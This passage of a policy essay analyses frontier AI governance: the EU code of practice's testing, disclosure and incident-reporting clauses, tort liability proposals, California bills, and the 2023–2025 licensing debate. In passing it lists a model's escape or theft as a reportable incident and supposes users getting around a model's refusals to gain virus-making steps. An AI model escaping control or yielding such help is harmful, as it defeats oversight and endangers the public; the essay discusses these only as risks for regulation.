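One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no reason to expect new dangers. Any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could easily use this exemption to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model, but would struggle to use it for its most powerful model yet.

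The other exemption applies if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. A company that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The rule is sensible for a field with few qualified evaluators, but it also means that a shortage of them need not delay a launch.

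Evaluators get considerable protection once a model is on sale. Companies must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

The evaluators have no say over the release. The company chooses them, reads their results and decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must later tell the AI Office how their findings informed its decision, but it could truthfully report that it had considered a warning and released the model anyway.

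### Public summaries and private reports

Under early drafts, companies were expected to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive details removed. By December 2024, the draft had a separate commitment on public transparency. The final text reduces this to a single measure, under which companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove commercially sensitive information, and they need not publish a summary of the report on a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

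The company first decides whether publication is necessary. It could argue that its report contains nothing outsiders need, and a researcher who disagreed would have to argue otherwise without having seen the report. Studies such as Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments depend on what companies publish, so this change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies do what they promised.

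The AI Office receives much more. Companies must give it their full frameworks and model reports, including all relevant test results, a justification for accepting the remaining risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They can redact these documents only on the basis of national security law. A regulator with enough staff could learn a lot from them, but the public has to trust it to act on what it learns.

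Incident reporting moved in the opposite direction. The November draft largely followed the Act's wording about undue delay, while the final text sets deadlines for a first report, which depend on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
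| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause the incident. That report covers the harm and the chain of events, but the full analysis of causes can come later. The company updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The drafters also stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less reluctant to file.

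These reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning of an incident.

The difference between the two clauses may have a legal explanation. Article 55 requires incident reporting but does not mention publishing safety reports, so developers could challenge the publication clause as the drafters' own addition. The risk list fits this explanation less well, because fundamental rights appear in the Act's own definition and were still downgraded. Four clauses are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

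### Five adjustments and no new instruments

The four clauses contain five substantial changes between the early drafts and the final text.

| Clause | Change | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Large-scale discrimination lost its place among the named risks | Looser |
| Risk list | Automated AI research became part of loss of control | Little change |
| Outside evaluation | An open request became a detailed duty with exemptions | Mixed |
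| Publication | Redacted documents became summaries, published where necessary | Looser |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" became fixed deadlines | Stricter |

All five changes adjusted an existing instrument, and none added or removed one. This count treats disclosure as a single instrument, whether a company reports to the public or to a government. If public disclosure is counted separately, the drafters could be said to have removed it, because a company that sees no need for a summary can publish nothing. The count would then be four adjustments and one removal.

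The choice of clauses also favours this result, since a comparison of testing and reporting clauses is unlikely to turn up a licence. The table of contents of the December draft provides a broader check. Its 19 commitments on systemic risk cover frameworks, assessment, security, whistleblowing and much else, but none concerns licences, liability, outside consent, a compute ceiling or a halt that outsiders can order. The final chapter has ten commitments and, as the earlier table showed, the same gaps. (The drafters merged many commitments, so a drop from 19 to ten does not mean that half the duties disappeared.)

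Birhane and colleagues were harsher, writing that the code "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. That is nearly accurate for human rights, although companies must still consider those risks. It oversimplifies the code as a whole, because the incident deadlines are tighter than the Act's wording and the December draft added considerable detail to the November one.

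Whistleblowing is a better example of an idea that shrank. The December draft gave it a separate commitment, but the final text mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". In a statement published with the final text and included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs urged the AI Office to create a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because existing legal protections were limited. They also mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", so the law seems at least partly responsible for the text delivering less than the drafters wanted.

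One provision of the EU code comes close to addressing who decides. A company's framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed with a model. A company could comply by answering that outsiders have no influence, but the AI Office would then have that answer in writing. The OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code has no equivalent.

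### The choice that legislators had made

One objection to blaming the code for the narrow range of policy options is that its drafters had no power to widen it. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the official position that the code helps developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The chairs could explain how to evaluate a model under Article 55, but they could not establish a licensing authority or create a right to compensation. The second sign in the earlier test for a nondecision is therefore missing, because this group could not have decided on any demand for a licence.

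Companies could still argue that the code exceeded its mandate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* observed that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. When Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that some measures went far beyond the Act's scope. A participant who makes this argument needs to show only that the drafters have no right to ask for outside testing or publication, not that either is a bad idea.

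The argument has merit, because a code is much less useful as a guide to the law if companies can't tell which parts reflect legal duties and which reflect the drafters' wishes. Companies are also entitled to ask that unelected experts leave new obligations to legislators. But the argument kept the discussion on the instruments in Article 55, so finding out who left out the others requires looking at the negotiations over the Act.

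Legislators knew of at least some of the alternatives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as combining outright bans on some uses of AI with conformity assessments modelled on product safety law, which check a system against the rules before it goes on sale. Many systems are checked by their own developers. Separate rules for general-purpose models came later in the negotiations. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed leaving these models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act was stricter, imposing duties that the Commission could enforce, but it did not require official approval before release. Liability was left to a separate directive, which the Commission later withdrew.

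This was an open disagreement between governments and parliamentarians who had the authority to choose. It may have involved intense lobbying, but it looks more like a decision than a nondecision. The claim that the code's drafters narrowed the options is therefore wrong, because they worked within a short list of instruments that legislators had already set.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

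The code also gives an incomplete picture of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and test their models itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a company signed the code. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

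The earlier table therefore correctly lists independent approval as "Absent" from the EU code, but a reader of that row alone would think European developers have more freedom than they do.

The Commission's power differs from pre-release approval mainly in timing. Under the code, a company confirms its safety framework at least two weeks before release and must send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The report on the model is due only when the model goes on the market. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith and it immediately sends a shorter report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Officials may therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after people start using the model.

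A late recall, like the shutdown promise in the Paris text, can't reach copies that users have already downloaded. An approval rule would let regulators object before any copies existed, though it would also delay harmless models.

A regulator also needs staff who can read the reports. The chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only about five to 15 developers, and warned that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Unless the threshold changes or the office adds staff, officials could receive more reports than they can examine.

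These powers make the clause changes more important. An incident report that arrives within two days gives the Commission time to restrict a model before it causes further harm. The drafters also used their limited authority to add substance. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack, although malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act.

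Demoting discrimination has the opposite effect. The Act covers systemic risks to fundamental rights, so the Commission could still investigate a model that posed one. But if the developer decided that its model posed no such risk, officials would have to start without the measurements and risk levels they receive for cyberattacks. They would probably need complaints from users or researchers to know where to look.

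The chairs hoped their chapter would become a starting point for global standards, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code may indicate which norms will shape expectations elsewhere. A government outside the EU could easily copy the chapter, but the power to recall a model comes from the Act. If it copied only the code, it would get the tests, thresholds and incident deadlines, but no regulator there would be able to overrule a developer's decision to release a model.

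## Liability

The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model, but withdrawal doesn't compensate people the model has already harmed. They would normally have to sue under tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract. Tort law applies to AI companies whatever they promise in a code. In California, for instance, anyone who injures another person through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" is responsible for the injury. Some proposals would make this law stricter for AI or easier for victims to use, and others would limit it.

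### Fault and causation

Most injury claims rest on negligence. A victim has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the developer caused the harm, but not that it was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger. The neighbour must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions, because the activity is dangerous however carefully people do it. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development the same way.

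Suppose a developer runs every test that its competitors run, and its model still helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Under negligence, the hospital would probably get nothing from the developer. Under strict liability, it could recover its losses, and the court would not have to decide how much testing was enough, which is difficult when experts disagree.

Causation remains a problem. Suppose a criminal attacks a hospital's computers using instructions from an AI model. The criminal chose to attack, the hospital may have neglected its software, and a search engine might have supplied the same instructions. A court has to decide whether the model made a difference, and the developer holds much of the evidence, such as usage logs and test results.

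### What a developer would spend

A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution under strict liability if its cost c satisfies

c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(D, A),

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution, D is the damage and A is what the company can pay. The invented figures below describe a company with assets of $5 billion.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
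|---|---|---|
| Damage | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Chance without the precaution | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance with the precaution | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Cost of the precaution | $10 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm avoided | $15 million | $50 million |
| Expected damages the company avoids | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Does the company buy it? | Yes | No |

The precaution against the catastrophe is better value for society, but the company rejects it. The company can lose only $5 billion, so it ignores the other $95 billion of damage. Under a negligence rule, the sums differ slightly because a careful company owes nothing, but the company makes the same two choices.

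In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill even more.

Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless companies more. In the example, the company would buy the precaution once it had to carry more than $35 billion of cover on top of its own assets, assuming premiums matched the risk exactly. But insurers would struggle to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and one claim could ruin several of them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's current proposal combines strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

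### Paying for near misses

The third part of Weil's proposal deals with losses that nobody could insure. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests punitive damages (money a defendant owes beyond the victim's loss) that "pull forward" the expected cost of a catastrophe into cases where the company can still pay.

Suppose the same carelessness could also cause a smaller accident with $100 million of damage, and the precaution cuts the chance of that accident from 10% to 5%. The catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of causing $95 billion of damage that the company could never pay, an expected loss of $95 million. To collect that amount through an accident with a 10% chance, a court would add $950 million to the compensation for the smaller accident. The precaution would then save the company about $55 million in expected payments, so the company would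 spend the $20 million.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so judges or legislators would have to change the rules. The award could also be too large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and this one is already 9.5 times the compensation.

The scheme also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 0.2% chance of happening, and the precaution halved that chance, the court would have to add $47.5 billion to the damages, but the company has only $5 billion. The precaution would save the company at most about $7.5 million, so the company would again refuse to pay for it. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter disasters enough if smaller incidents rarely precede them.

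A company might also find a cheap way to prevent the smaller accident without making the catastrophe less likely. It would then avoid the punitive damages, and the public would lose the warning the accident would have provided. One suggestion in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, was to award higher damages when preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That seems right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how the two risks are related even though the catastrophe has never occurred.

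### The European directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a more modest change, an AI Liability Directive that would have left each country to choose between negligence and strict liability. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's two main tools. A court could order a company to disclose technical documents if a claim was plausible, even before the victim sued. If the victim proved the other parts of the case, the court could also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm, and the defendant would have to disprove this.

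Disclosure had to be necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. For AI systems outside the Act's high-risk class, the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also seemed to exclude harm from a human decision that relied on an AI recommendation. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for more, including strict liability for operators of high-risk systems.

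Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that national governments' diplomats were indifferent to the directive, and that some people questioned the need for it because the EU was already extending its product liability law to software. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German conservative who had just begun work on it as Parliament's lead negotiator, called this a "strategic mistake", according to Kroet (2025). Some of his colleagues welcomed the withdrawal and called the proposal "unnecessary and premature". Industry groups also welcomed the withdrawal, HR Policy Global reported, while civil society organisations wrote to the Commission in favour of liability rules. The Commission confirmed its decision that July, after Parliament and the member states had six months to object,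 according to Euronews (2025).

The timing of the withdrawal made people suspect American pressure. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, noted that it followed the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised European technology rules. His speech may have contributed, but the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and the governments' indifference explains that lack of progress better than the speech does.

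Neither supporters nor opponents of the Commission's proposal had strong evidence. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *AI Liability* cites a 2020 survey in which companies named liability risk as the most important obstacle to using AI. Supporters could cite this as a reason for clearer rules, and opponents as a reason for fewer liability claims. Critics also faulted the Commission for offering little scientific or empirical support for its proposal.

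The episode comes close to a nondecision. The proposal was specific, Parliament and the governments could have adopted it, and the Commission withdrew it before Parliament voted. But the Commission acted in public and gave a reason, and companies were one of several groups that welcomed the withdrawal.

The revised product liability law covers some of the same cases. It applies to AI software that causes injury, property damage or loss of data, but excludes purely financial losses and damage to business property. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal when a frontier model has dangers its developer did not foresee.

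### A trade in California

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers that spent over $100 million training a very large model to write safety protocols. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. An early version of the bill allowed penalties before a model had harmed anyone.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for a shift from "pre-harm enforcement" to a "deterrence model", in which companies would choose their own precautions and be liable for any catastrophe they caused. It argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe good practice, and that developers were better placed than most to find out what worked.

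The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 narrowed developers' liability. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, explained that civil penalties would now apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and a court would consider the quality of a company's safety protocol in judging whether it had been careful enough. The amendments also removed the proposed state office that was to supervise developers. Calvin presented the changes as answers to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers.

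Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It praised the link between liability and safety protocols, but still objected that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, therefore asked for more reliance on liability, which complicates the idea that companies simply want to exclude it from the policy options. But Anthropic wanted liability to replace powers to act before damage occurred. The bill dealt with catastrophes, which the example above suggests the threat of damages deters least effectively. Anthropic's letter acknowledged part of this problem by listing insurance rules and private regulators as other ways to strengthen incentives.

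Other opponents were not satisfied. People in California's start-up community argued that the bill would create new civil liability and discourage innovation. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but found "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message mainly questioned whether the law should select models by their cost and computing power instead of the actual risks of their use. He could have raised that objection to the bill's scope even if it had no liability provisions. The bill's successor, SB 53, imposes no general duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

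### Bills in both directions

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A children's rights institute and a social media safety group sponsored the bill. The trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it as premature and likely to increase liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A claimant must still prove fault and causation, so the law does not make a careful developer liable.

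In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish specified information about those models. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley instead proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. The Senate draft mentioned earlier, which includes a duty of care, takes a similar approach to their bill. Businesses are also divided. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November 2026.

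### The shield in SB 813

California's SB 813 was the clearest attempt to exchange testing for immunity. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the bill's certifiers. Private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

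The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrated the possible consequences with a hypothetical company that notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars but sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

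Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already take good certification into account and should be free to disregard bad certification. The state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed the bill, but they objected to its vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Nobody had yet run such a scheme for AI, so all of these arguments were about incentives and legal design.

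McNerney weakened the shield at the committee's hearing in April 2025, and it kept shrinking:

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Court presumes the developer took due care unless the evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | None stated |
| September 2026 (law) | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

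The bill still contained the presumption when the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) examined it in May. The provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer include it, and the same analysis records TechNet's objection that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The final wording on lawsuits came from an amendment, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes only to "further stakeholder feedback".

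The statute that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped the liability shield (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). It gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verifiers, and developers do not have to hire one. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. An audit can help a company in court, but a jury may still find that the company was careless.

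### How a code reaches the courtroom

Even without a statute, courts often use industry codes in the way SB 813 spelled out. A judge or jury in a negligence case has to decide what a reasonable developer does, and the codes describe it. A claimant could argue that a company promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and then released a model without checking them. In another case, a company could argue that it ran every test in the code and that nobody in the industry did more. Either argument could work even if the code has no liability clause.

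American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care but do not have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A judge could likewise decide that all AI companies tested too little. But a judge who knows little about AI may lack the confidence to do that and prefer to rely on a code that governments have endorsed, so a weak code could lower the standard of care.

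The connection is more direct in Europe, where national courts can use duties under the AI Act as benchmarks for fault. Disclosure also matters, because if a published test shows that a model could help an attacker, its developer will find it hard to argue that a later attack was unforeseeable. That helps victims, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage testing for such dangers.

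### A centrepiece or a gap-filler

Even people who favour tort law disagree about how much it can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. A company that must pay in full for the harm it causes has a reason to find out which precautions work, whereas a regulator has to know this already.

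One weakness of relying on liability is that courts are slow. In October 2024, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, 15 months after his death, a federal judge ruled only that most of her claims could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company should have done. Developers can release several generations of models in the time a case like this takes, and they learn little from a settlement about the standard they have to meet.

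Open models raise a different difficulty because their developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. Under SB 1047's August amendments, which were meant to set fair limits, a developer would be responsible for an attack only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and someone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt an existing model would have no duties under the bill. Strict liability would be harsher. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from most of its good uses but could have to pay for the bad ones, so it might stop releasing models whose benefits exceed their harms. Weil's supporters could answer that if an open release is more dangerous, its developer should bear that cost.

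Liability might deter smaller firms too little or burden them too much. A start-up with $50 million has even less to lose from a catastrophe than the company in the example, so the threat of damages would hardly change its behaviour. Compulsory insurance would correct that, but the premium could keep the start-up out of the market, while a company such as Google could easily pay it. Legislators could reduce this effect by requiring insurance only for the most capable models, which few small firms can afford to train.

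### The federal task force

The Trump administration has started to look at liability without proposing a new law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported on 30 October that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force was holding its first meeting that week. The group is to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice-chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He and Trump both say they will enforce existing laws strictly, though Ferguson has also warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

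At the end of October the group still had to publish its goals and strategy. Its power over compensation is limited because state courts and legislatures make most American tort law. It could recommend that federal agencies bring more cases. Or it could conclude that existing law is adequate, which would give opponents of a new liability statute an argument.

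## Licensing and independent approval

A licensing or approval rule lets an outside authority refuse permission before a model hurts someone, whereas courts award damages afterward. People who argue about such rules often agree on how to test a model but disagree about whose interpretation of the results should count.

### One disputed test under four arrangements

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. In a laboratory trial, novices using the model completed 34% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, above the company's threshold of 30%. Its scientists think the trial exaggerated the danger, because some of the novices had studied biology and the released version will refuse such requests. An outside tester expects users to get around the refusals within days. Two more months of testing would probably resolve the disagreement.

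If the company assesses itself, its managers choose between the two readings. They may decide to wait, or they may side with their scientists and launch on schedule, in which case people outside the company might never hear about the disagreement.

An outside auditor who can only report has no power to stop a launch. If the auditor writes that the model exceeded the threshold and that its safeguards look weak, the managers can launch it anyway. The report could still matter later, for example if a victim's lawyer obtains it or a regulator with separate powers reads it.

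Where each model needs approval, the company can't launch until an authority consents. The authority can withhold consent without proving that the model is dangerous, so officials who were unsure would probably ask for the extra two months of testing. If the scientists were right, the public would have waited for nothing. The result also depends on what happens when the authority misses its deadline. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would let the developer go ahead, so an understaffed agency could let through models it had not finished evaluating.

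A licence applies to the company. Officials might have inspected its laboratories and procedures a year earlier, and they might never see this trial. The company can launch if it meets the licence conditions. If it breaks them, the authority can suspend the licence and halt all the company's work on such models. That threat should make managers careful, though officials may hesitate to shut down a large company over one disputed percentage.

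| Arrangement | Who can say no before release | Likely result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-assessment | The company's managers | Released on schedule |
| Outside audit that only reports | The company's managers | Released on schedule, with the dispute on record |
| Approval of each model | An outside authority | Held for two months |
| Licence for the company | The company's managers, within the licence conditions | Released on schedule, with the licence at risk if the company broke a condition |

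Approval is the only one of these arrangements that gives an outsider a veto over an individual release. A licence, however, can keep a careless company from training dangerous models at all. Legislators can combine the two, as Sanders and Casar proposed. American aviation law has done so for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each aircraft design as well as airlines.

But independent approval can become self-assessment again. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator with few experts would be tempted to rely on a developer's staff in the same way.

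### The licensing proposals of 2023

Frontier developers were among the first to ask for licences. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems. The agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, 2023). According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators who supported a federal AI agency included the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

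Altman's written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more cautious and suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Registration is a much weaker requirement, because a company only has to tell the government what it is doing, without waiting for approval.

The other two witnesses disagreed with each other (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and did not think a new agency was needed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, similar to the one for new drugs. He also warned that badly designed rules might do little except keep small companies out.

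Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint for governing AI nine days later. It proposed that a new agency license developers of highly capable models, who would have to notify the agency of large training runs and test their models before release. Operators of the data centres that run these models would also need licences. Microsoft was one of the few companies that already had such data centres, so it might have gained customers from the rule.

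That July, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made the argument in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer may struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly. They wanted experts to develop safety standards and companies to report to regulators. They also discussed several ways to enforce the standards. The most demanding was to require a licence to develop or deploy frontier models, which they acknowledged could slow innovation or invite regulatory capture.

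Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, followed in September with an outline for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The outline did not become law. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that relied on compulsory government evaluation instead of licensing.

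These proposals often did not clearly distinguish licensing a company from approving a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's conditions mostly concerned a company's procedures, while Altman spoke of licensing systems. A senator could have supported all of these proposals without deciding whether an official should read the test results before each launch.

The White House commitments of July 2023, which companies helped to produce, came out in the middle of this debate. They include no licensing requirement, although two of the signatories, OpenAI and Microsoft, had publicly asked for one. One likely reason is that all seven signatories had to accept the same text. Google, for example, had told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields.

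### Whether licences protect the companies that hold them

Critics said the requests were meant to limit competition. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called burdensome licensing requirements a bad idea and said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. These critics had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups and Meta gave its models away.

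The economic argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in staff, tests and legal advice. That would be 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. Delay has a similar effect, because a company that already sells a popular model can survive a six-month wait more easily than one with nothing to sell. A condition that developers monitor how people use their models would also rule out open models.

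Altman said in 2023 that licensing rules should apply to the leading developers and spare small companies and researchers. A high enough threshold for computing power would do this at first. But computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies over time. Officials could keep raising it, but established companies would then have a reason to lobby against each increase.

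Whether a licence protects existing companies also depends on its design. A city that issues a fixed number of taxi permits shields its existing drivers from new competitors, whereas anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence. The 2023 proposals were more like the driving licence, although a test can still favour companies that helped to write it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if AI is as powerful as its developers claim, licensing would give a few companies full access to it and leave everyone else with whatever those companies chose to sell. In his view, a high threshold for licensing makes this worse, because the models it covers are the ones that give their owners the most power. He preferred to regulate how people use AI and to keep the models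 open.

Supporters of licensing can reply that only a few companies can afford to train these models anyway, and that without licences the same companies would hold the same power unsupervised. This argument is convincing as long as the leading models stay closed, but weaker if another company is about to release an equally capable open model, because licensing could then prevent that power from spreading. Whether that would be good depends on what the model can do. People will probably agree with Howard if they expect it mainly to write software, but probably not if they expect it to help make viruses.

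Licences may benefit the public even if they also benefit large companies. Bank licensing, for example, protects depositors by keeping out fraudsters, though it also helps existing banks by keeping out new competitors.

### Altman's change of position

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after his first appearance, he opposed requiring the government's prior approval for models. Asked how such a requirement would affect the race with other countries, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he still wanted "sensible regulation", provided that it "does not slow us down".

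Others in the industry had also changed their position. Lima-Strong (2025) described the executives at the hearing as urging a hands-off approach. But when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help develop standards, the three executives other than Altman said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

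Someone can consistently support a licence for developers and oppose official approval of each model. Altman could claim consistency on these grounds, but his 2023 proposal to license AI systems themselves weakens that claim.

Other explanations are less generous. Peter Wildeford, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Under President Biden, senators had mostly asked how to restrain AI, and under President Trump they asked how to build more of it. Altman may not have expected a licensing law even in 2023. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk, a category that carries heavier duties.

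The theory that OpenAI wanted licences to exclude competitors doesn't explain the timing well. The company opposed licensing in 2025, when it had more serious rivals than in 2023 and so more to gain from a barrier to entry. It could have reasoned that its new rivals were either rich enough to get a licence or Chinese and not subject to the licensing rules. Or it may have cared more about keeping its own speed than about slowing its rivals.

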